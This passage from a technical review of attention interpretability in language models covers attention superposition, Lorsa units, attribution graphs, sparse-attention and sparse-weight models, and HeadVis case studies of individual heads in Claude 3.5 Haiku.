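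Most Lorsa units are inactive, like most attention SAE features in these experiments. Units that share query and key matrices often do related things, but sometimes no common theme is visible. It is also hard to claim that a unit has been understood independently when 63 others depend on the same matrices. He et al. also looked for units in different layers that work together as previous-token and induction heads do. Their early attempts in the full models failed, but they recovered an induction circuit in a two-layer toy transformer.

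### Whether real models use attention superposition

Jermyn et al. wrote in 2025 that they had become more confident in attention superposition, both across heads and across layers. He et al. also consider the hypothesis well supported. In May 2026, however, Luger et al. wrote that they suspected some attention units are spread over several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. Jermyn also co-authored that paper, so the disagreement is mainly about what counts as confirmation.

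Lorsa provides the largest count. He and colleagues estimated how much each original head contributes to each unit in Pythia, then counted the heads needed to make up 90% of each unit. About half of the units need only one head, a quarter need two, and a quarter need three or more. The paper's main text puts the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%, which would match only those that need three or more. The share also depends on the 90% threshold, since a unit that gets 85% of its contribution from one head counts as spread.

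The "you" unit draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5, but both perform induction, and a researcher could identify the behaviour from either head alone. The unit might therefore reflect duplication, which counting the heads it draws on would not reveal. Luger and colleagues want an example that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. A behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads would also be convincing if each head seemed to do something else when strongly active.

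He et al. also cite heads that do several unrelated jobs as evidence for superposition. Luger et al. explain why such heads need not involve superposition. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions. It can use one direction for digits and another for web links, and later layers can distinguish the two from that head's output alone. The finding that most heads in GPT-2 small do several jobs therefore doesn't settle whether they involve superposition.

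*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple pieces that add up to the original matrices. Each piece of a query or key matrix reads one direction from the residual stream and can write to any number of the layer's heads. Training favours decompositions in which only a few pieces matter on a given text and the rest can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. This is a stricter test than good reconstruction.

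In one layer, one query piece and one key piece together produce attention to the previous token and other recent ones. Both pieces matter on more than 96% of tokens. Their weights are largest in the layer's best previous-token head but are also substantial in others. Ablating the query piece strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended heavily to them, while ablating any other query piece made no distinguishable difference. The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks to make most of the heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text.

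Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of its own work describes these as algorithms distributed across heads. The ablation supports that description better than any count of contributions could, because removing one piece changed several heads at once. But this is still not the example that Luger and colleagues are looking for, because the main previous-token head is recognisable on its own. Weak evidence also suggests that each head reads mostly different information from the tokens it attends to. If so, the heads may behave like one wide previous-token head that the architecture has divided into several.

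These results make it likely that real models spread some attention behaviours over several heads. It remains unproven whether they also pack in more units than the heads could hold separately, as the toy models do.

### How many dimensions a unit needs

Attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a single output direction. This makes a unit easy to describe, because its activity at any position is one number. Luger and colleagues object that a single direction also splits up behaviours that belong together. Copying a repeated token is one simple rule, but a unit with one output direction can copy only one thing. Lorsa therefore has separate units for inducing "you", last names and abbreviations. If every token needed its own unit, a layer would need about 50,000 units to cover Pythia's vocabulary, but it has only 6K.

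Giving every attention unit the same higher number of dimensions would not obviously be better. Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features by their mixing weights, since features that use the same mixture of heads attend to the same places and differ only in what they copy. They expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying, but the group sizes followed a smooth power law with no natural break. The two-layer SAE gave the same result. Attention units may therefore have any number of dimensions. The grouping also partly answers the objection, because researchers can learn low-dimensional features and then group those with the same attention pattern.

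No such remedy exists on the query-key side, where narrow units have not worked. Lorsa did much worse with small queries and keys, and QK diagonalisation stalled with single pairs of directions. He et al. suggest that an induction unit may need many dimensions because it has to match many possible previous tokens. Luger et al. suspect that no sum of heads with one-dimensional circuits can approximate every real head well. Many units might need only two to six dimensions, which people have managed to interpret before, but others might need nearly as many as a full head, and nobody has much experience interpreting units that large.

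Luger and colleagues propose trying the existing methods on a few early-layer heads that people can already interpret. One candidate is the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year, connects the pieces of long words, and links each line break to an earlier one. A successful decomposition should find a separate unit for each of these three behaviours and reproduce the head's output from those units.

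## Circuit graphs that include attention

An attribution graph shows how sparse features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic's first graphs showed what attention heads copied but not why the heads attended where they did. Researchers have since tried adding the missing information to the graph and retraining the model so its attention is easier to trace.

### Building a graph from transcoder features

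Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder to replace all of a model's MLP layers. They used up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The resulting full replacement model keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, but reconstruction errors also compound from layer to layer.

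Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. As Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, this model adds the reconstruction error back at each layer, which restores the original MLP outputs. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scale factors at their values for that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, but this is not evidence that the features are good, since the error terms would compensate for even a very poor transcoder.

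Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own, so when they compared transcoders with neurons, they also measured how much the model's predictions changed.

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A_(s→t) = f_s w_(s→t)

where f_s is the strength of s, and w_(s→t) is how much one unit of s adds to the input of t. That weight sums over every route from s to t through the residual stream and the OV circuits of the attention heads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the activation threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one.

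About a hundred features are active at each token, and a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### What frozen attention hides

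Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its effect. But with the patterns frozen, a feature that affects the output only by changing where a head attends has no edge.

The toy head from the Aunt Sally example puts 0.971 of its attention on "Sally". Suppose a "Sally" feature has strength 2 there, and each unit of strength would add 1.5 to the input of a "say Sally" feature at the second "Aunt" if the attention were 1. The edge between them has weight 2 × 1.5 × 0.971 = 2.91. Suppose also that the head uses the feature "previous token was Aunt" only in its key. Deleting that feature would reduce the attention on "Sally" to 0.384 and the contribution to 1.15, but the frozen graph implies no change because it has no edge for the feature through this head.

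In the simplest case, such as the real Aunt Sally prompt, the main edge runs directly from a feature on one token to the same token in the output.

The gap also affects graphs with more structure. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their first letters, but hardly any influence from "National" on the output. The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly because it affects attention patterns, which the graph cannot show.

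According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, several groups have reimplemented attribution graphs for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Freezing attention weights remains common. *DifFRACT* (2026), for example, traces features in FLUX.1, an image generator, and stores the attention weights for each prompt and each generation step.

### Too many paths

To explain an edge's attention, researchers first have to know which heads carried the influence between its two features. This is hard when the features are many layers apart, because at each layer in between, information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options at each layer, which makes 169 routes across two layers and about 1.8 trillion across eleven. Routes can also pass through different token positions, which increases the number further.

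One backward pass through the frozen model sums the effects along all these routes, so calculating the edge takes little compute. Splitting the total by route takes much more. Cross-layer transcoders do not solve this problem, because their features still influence one another through chains of attention heads.

Kamath and colleagues avoid it by cutting the graph at every layer. If all influence has to pass through a feature before it reaches the next attention layer, no edge can involve a chain of heads. They considered three ways to do this:

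- multi-token transcoders in place of the attention layers, whose features each move through a mixture of heads in one layer
- SAEs on the output of each attention layer, alongside the transcoders
- SAEs on the residual stream at each layer, with edges only between adjacent layers

They chose the residual-stream SAEs because, with the other two methods, errors accumulated in the residual stream across layers and error nodes came to dominate the graph. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the whole stream at each layer, so it does not have to build on earlier reconstructions.

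The drawback is that steps through the MLP layers are no longer linear. A transcoder bypasses the MLP's nonlinear function, but an influence between two residual-stream features has to pass through the real MLP. Kamath and colleagues estimate this influence from gradients, which may be hard to interpret or hold only for the given prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to avoid this problem.

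### Head loadings

Once the graph is cut, the influence of a feature on one in the next layer has three parts, which go through attention, the MLP and the residual connection. The attention part is a sum over the heads of a single layer. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, the contribution of head h is

loading of h = f_s f_t (d_tᵀ W_O^h W_V^h d_s) a_ij^h

Here f_s and f_t are the features' strengths, d_s and d_t are their directions, and a_ij^h is the head's attention weight. The middle factor measures how much the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. The table uses invented numbers for three heads, with feature strengths of 2 and 1.5.

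| Head | Attention from "Aunt" to "Sally" | OV factor | Loading | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 2.91 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Head 3 carries none of this influence, even though it would stand out on a heat map. A researcher would start with head 1 and use QK attribution to find the feature pairs that contribute to its attention score. "Previous token was Aunt" would appear in those pairs but would still have no edge of its own through head 1. The combined method therefore gives a linear graph with separate explanations of attention attached to its edges. It does not give a single number for a feature's total effect on both what heads copy and where they attend.

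The method works best when a few heads account for most of an edge. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, observe that head loadings are usually too spread out to give simple attention circuits, and attribute this to superposition across heads. Several heads doing the same job would also produce spread-out loadings, so the spread alone does not establish superposition.

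### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, the group that developed Lorsa, replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) describes the group's earlier pipeline, which combined SAEs with transcoders. It made every step through OV circuits and MLPs strictly linear, so the researchers could compute each node's effect without a gradient approximation. The QK circuits were not linear.

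OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models in February 2026, according to the news list of its software library, *Llamascopium*. These models use transcoder features for the MLP layers and Lorsa units for attention. In He and colleagues' design, each Lorsa unit reads one number from each position and writes in one direction. Groups of units share query and key weights, so they have the same attention pattern.

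With both kinds of layer replaced, influence between two nodes travels only along the residual stream, apart from the error terms. The effect of a feature s at position j on a Lorsa unit at position i is

f_s (w_v · d_s) a_ij

where w_v is the direction the unit reads and a_ij is its attention weight. The effect of the unit on a later transcoder feature t at position i is

z_i (w_o · e_t)

where z_i is the unit's strength, w_o the direction it writes and e_t the direction the feature's encoder reads. Neither formula has a sum over heads, so the graph needs no head loadings. The Lorsa unit is itself a node, and a longer route through attention appears as a chain of such nodes.

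Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that anyone can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's page for one layer, *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, lists about 16,000 units, of which 64 are active at a time.

The graphs show transcoder features as circles and Lorsa units as triangles. Selecting a triangle lists the features that contributed most to that unit's attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes this list as including both query-key pairs and single features. A single feature's contribution is the total over everything it pairs with. A user can therefore see what a unit copied and why it attended to that position.

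However, the explanation of attention applies to the Lorsa unit, and the original heads may attend to the same token for other reasons. Starting Lorsa from the model's own query and key weights, as OpenMOSS recommends, should reduce this risk but cannot rule it out. Lorsa also leaves more of an attention layer's output unexplained than an SAE does, and a complete replacement model combines these errors with those of the transcoders. Anthropic abandoned its layer-by-layer replacements for attention because such errors accumulated. Adding the errors back makes the graph match the original model on one prompt, but their influence remains unexplained.

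### Retraining a model to attend less

Draye and colleagues keep the attention heads and retrain the model to use fewer links between positions. They put a gate on each link, which is open with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If g_ij is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, the head's output is

o_i = W_O Σ_j g_ij a_ij v_j

The gate uses the same queries and keys as the attention weights, so the researchers can load an existing model's weights unchanged. In the toy head, the product of query and key is 1 for "Bob", so the gate is open 73% of the time. If training lowers the product to −5, the gate is open only 0.7% of the time.

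The training objective is to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. The training procedure automatically strengthens the penalty on open gates when the loss is below the target and weakens it when the loss is above.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |
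| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. A loss increase of 0.02 raises perplexity by about 2%, and an increase of 0.04 by about 4%. The paper's claim that the models retain their original loss is therefore slightly overstated, but the increase is small. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. GPT-2 was retrained on texts of only 64 tokens, but a preliminary test on Llama 3.2 1B used a context of 8,192 tokens. In that test, the sparse and ordinary versions found a hidden fact in a long text about equally often (91.9% and 91.8%).

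The retrained models have smaller circuits. When GPT-2 copies a string of letters, explaining 90% of its preference for the right answer took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all tasks and both retrained models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links between positions.

Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and built ten attribution graphs. They measured a component's share of an edge by blocking the component, recomputing the edge and subtracting the result from the original, instead of cutting the graph at each layer. This method avoids listing every route, but it counts a route that passes through two heads towards both.

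On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to reach 90% of an edge's attribution. Most of the simplification therefore came from each head reading fewer positions. Closed gates contribute exactly zero, so skipping them cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes. The researchers did not repeat this analysis for OLMo because training a cross-layer transcoder on a model of that size would have cost too much.

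Retraining also nearly eliminated GPT-2's heavy attention to the beginning-of-text token from layer 5 onwards. This fits the view that heads use attention sinks when they have no useful information to move, since a head with all its gates closed reads nothing and so doesn't need a sink.

The main reservation is that the sparse model computes its answers differently from the original GPT-2. On two tasks, the most important heads in the two models overlapped by about 40–50%. Individual links overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they wanted retraining to reorganise the model into something simpler. The graphs are useful to someone who intends to run the retrained model. They can also suggest which heads to examine in the original, but explaining the original's behaviour still requires testing those heads there.

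### Sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also keep only about a quarter of the activations. Each neuron or attention channel (one coordinate of a query, key or value) can then connect to only a few others, so researchers can read the connections directly, without a feature dictionary.

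Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they mean-ablated as many parts as they could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. The remaining circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

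The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is active for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the end of the string is constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit therefore explains both where the head attends and what it copies, which a graph with frozen attention cannot do.

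Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens. A later head carries this average in its query and turns it into a yes-or-no decision, using an attention sink as part of the computation. When the average is low, the later head attends mostly to the sink. When it is high, the head attends elsewhere and signals a nested list.

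Averaging weakens the signal from open brackets as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. The researchers predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. This is some of the best evidence that researchers can learn about dense models from sparse ones, although models with different circuits can have the same weakness.

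Some circuits are harder to isolate than others. The parts of the string circuit have only 41 connections in total, 9 of which the circuit uses. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out other parts that have another 1,217. On more complex tasks, a concept is often spread across several nodes that also have other functions.

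Sparse weights require far more compute than sparse attention. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. They had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. Draye and colleagues, by contrast, used a single GPU to retrain a 7-billion-parameter model with sparse attention, but its neurons and features became no easier to read, so interpreting them still requires transcoders.

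*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in the OpenAI model and in other sparse and dense models. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. Lin and colleagues describe the standard this project aims for as writing a short program that predicts when a given weight matters.

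Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. The training objective is to match the dense model's predictions, even when a forward pass switches between the models partway through.

In a test with two four-layer models, the researchers found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark. They changed it from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second edit, to a channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results show that some properties translate between the models, but not yet that the dense model's heads use those properties in the same way, because the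 researchers did not trace how its attention used the edited representations.

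## Studying one head with attention patterns and features together

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time, so a head in a graph gets its name from what it does on that prompt. Kamath and colleagues warn that they labeled heads this way and do not expect them to play only those roles on other text. HeadVis, an interactive tool that Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released in May 2026, combines attention patterns with sparse features so that researchers can study a single head over ordinary text. Luger and colleagues used it on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, ranging from one they could explain easily to one they only partly understand.

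### From metrics to feature pairs

A typical investigation with HeadVis has four steps:

1. Choose a head with an extreme value on some metric, such as its average weight on the previous token or the entropy of its attention, which measures how spread out the weights are.
2. Read its attention patterns on many texts. HeadVis sorts the texts into ten bands by the head's largest attention weight. It ignores the first token, which is often an attention sink.
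3. Take the token pairs for which the head's output is largest, collect the queries, keys and outputs, and plot each set by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Separate clusters suggest separate jobs.
4. Run attributions on particular token pairs. QK attribution shows which features made the head attend. OV attribution pairs features at the attended token with features that the head writes at the reading position.

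Only the last step needs a feature dictionary. Luger and colleagues used a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose features span several layers.

The published code requires users to connect their own model, but *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced ready-made pages on Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models. Users can rank a model's heads by metrics such as induction score. With that ranking in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, users can find a head that follows repeated mentions of the species name "Glenea anticepunctata".

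### Rhyme as induction

HeadVis computes the induction score on ordinary text as the average attention weight on the token pairs where literal induction would attend. Haiku's early-layer induction heads often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. The score only partly detects these "fuzzy" heads because it counts only matches between identical tokens.

One fuzzy head attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so plain induction cannot explain this. QK attribution pairs a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The fuzziness is entirely in the QK circuit, because OV attribution pairs "current token is a line break" with "say a line break", as in literal induction.

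A July 2025 note by Chris Olah, published by Anthropic, gives a notation that makes the comparison easier. For any property X, prev(X) is a feature for "the previous token had X", and say(X) is a feature that makes the model produce X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X). An induction head matches X at the query with prev(X) at the key, and its OV circuit turns any property Y at the key position into say(Y). X is a particular token in literal induction and a sound in the rhyming head, but the rest of the mechanism is the same.

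This may not hold for every fuzzy head, since some may copy information as abstract as what they match. Luger and colleagues found other fuzzy heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described had a copying score of only 0.20, so it rarely repeated the token it attended to. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy word for word, from concept induction heads, which copy meanings and are important for translation.

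### A head with three jobs

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. Some early heads compute the width of a line by attending from its line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on ordinary text and found that it has two other functions.

| Job | Attends from | Attends to |
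| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring lines | A line break | The previous line break |
| Joining the two tokens of a year | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Joining the pieces of a long word | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

These three jobs covered most of the examples they looked at. The attention patterns alone suggested them, but tokens that look different to a reader can have similar queries and keys, in which case the head would be doing only one job. The PCA plots made this unlikely. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters that matched the three jobs, even though the PCA had no information about which token pair belonged to which job.

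Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. The directions with the most variation may not affect the attention scores, and the plot may leave out the only directions that distinguish two jobs.

The same head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, although its attention patterns and feature pairs both suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues do not explain the cut-off.

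Looking at ordinary text can also help researchers predict a model's mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues found that heads which normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend to "@@" instead. In code diffs, this string marks the start of a changed section, where it may make sense to restart the count. They then inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line length. The heads attended partly to it, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt.

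They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}", and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

### Polysemantic heads without superposition

The line-width head is polysemantic, but this alone does not show superposition, because a head can write in different directions for different tasks. Suppose the head writes (1, 0) for a year and (0, 1) for a line break. A later component that reads along (1, 0) receives 1 for the year and 0 for the line break, so it can tell them apart using only this head's output. A head with 64 dimensions can write in up to 64 independent directions.

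An MLP neuron has only one output direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues say this is superposition by definition.

That depends on the definition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses the word only when a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. For instance, a network can multiply x and y by computing

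(x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Some neurons then respond to x + y and others to x − y. Each looks polysemantic to someone who varies x and y separately, although the network represents only two quantities and has room for both. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) also sets aside, as a trivial case, features that are merely rotated away from the neurons. Bricken and colleagues obtained polysemantic neurons in models where superposition was impossible.

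I think the claim about neurons is too strong, but the contrast with heads still holds.

Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head involves superposition, since other heads may share its three functions. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition may help settle this, because its pieces can span several heads.

### An answer-selection head without clusters

The third head is one of the heads that pick out the right option in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts where it attends most strongly is a multiple-choice question. This is unsurprising because such questions are a small part of ordinary text, and a whole head is unlikely to serve only them. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head does, which Luger and colleagues find typical of middle layers. In the PCA plots, its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

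Feature attributions suggested that the head followed a common rule in a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key features marked some content as relevant, and the query features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit then copied that content. But each text involved a different set of features, so the head might have one general job or many separate jobs with the same structure.

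They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to nearly the same direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in contexts other than multiple choice. These features were nearly orthogonal to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream, so the key matrix had aligned them.

For example, suppose two features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the key matrix maps them to (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8, and a query of (1, 0) gives both a score of 3. The head can then attend to both equally, although they remain distinct in the rest of the model. Features converged in the same way on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

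Many feature pairs could plausibly belong to one rule, because Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case in the same model, Haiku. Its boundary heads detect that a line is almost full. QK attribution on one prompt paired a key feature for a previous line of 40–60 characters with a query feature for a current count of 35–50. This pair is part of a more general rule, in which the QK circuit aligns each character count with a slightly larger line width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly as long as the last one. The researchers could check this rule across the whole range because character counts and line widths are numbers, but relevance has no such scale.

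Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single job, but they are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and "relevant content" is a loose description that many features could fit. With a more precise description, they could check every example in the dataset for exceptions.

*Copy Suppression* describes a head in GPT-2 small that makes a token less likely when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This rule explains 76.9% of the head's effect. It also explains why studies of narrow tasks had found heads that seemed to favour the wrong answer.

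### Attending to the odd one out

The tokens most involved in the fourth head's attention are mainly places, with some people and sports teams. One example did not fit the initial impression that the head linked related names. The head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is better known for playing for the Nets. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

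They then generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Choosing among the five at random would give 20%.

The queries and keys show how this happens. The researchers recorded the head's query for each country and its key for each city in short fixed sentences, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. They call the result same-set suppression.

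| Pair | Average cosine similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Country and its own cities, residual stream | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other cities' keys | +0.01 |

The query and key matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one, so a country's query lowers the scores of its own cities and has almost no specific effect on other cities. If the foreign city scores 0 and the other four score −3 each, softmax gives the foreign city 83% of the attention that the five share, although nothing about it matches the country.

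This explains the head's behavior well on the artificial sentences, but not on ordinary text. Some of the texts on which the head attends strongly are not about places. In others, it attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

### Tokens that carry features from earlier heads

In one ordinary example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". This looked like an error, but the strongest feature pair in the QK attribution was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

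The researchers ranked all heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head's keys read. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) distinguishes three ways one head can affect a later one: through the later head's queries, keys or values. The Ivory case is an example of an effect through keys, called K-composition.

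They also replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a".

| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
| --- | --- |
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Median of 51 other African countries | 0.27 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

The low figures for Zambia and Lusaka fit same-set suppression. But the median of 0.27 means that being a different country from Zambia is not enough to produce a weight of 0.87. Something more specific to "Ivory Coast" must contribute, and the suppression rule does not identify it.

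*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traced a similar case in GPT-2 small, where one head uses information written by another. On an indirect-object prompt, head 4.11 attends from "went" to the name before it and writes, at "went", the information that this token followed a name. When "John" appears again, induction head 5.5 attends from it to "went" because the head's key at "went" uses that information. Editing the components behind head 5.5's query and key removed this attention entirely.

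A token can also hold a summary of a longer passage. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some heads collect information about sentiment at intermediate tokens, such as a comma or a repeated name. Later heads read it there, as well as attending directly to words such as adjectives. A heat map with a bright square on a comma may therefore be faithful even though it looks implausible. To interpret it, a researcher has to know which features are at the comma and which heads put them there.

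### Competition between keys

The HeadVis attributions cover one query and one key at a time, so they would miss any rule that depends on competition between keys. A head can implement "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. With scores of 8 for A, 4 for B and 0 for one other token, A gets 98% of the attention. If A is absent, B gets 98%, although its score is still 4. QK attribution would list the same feature pairs for B in both cases.

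The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B seems to follow a rule of this kind, where B is the beginning-of-text token. Luger and colleagues do not know how common such rules are, or whether they are a basic part of how attention works. They also point out that researchers have done less work on heads that attend over long distances, where many more keys compete for attention.
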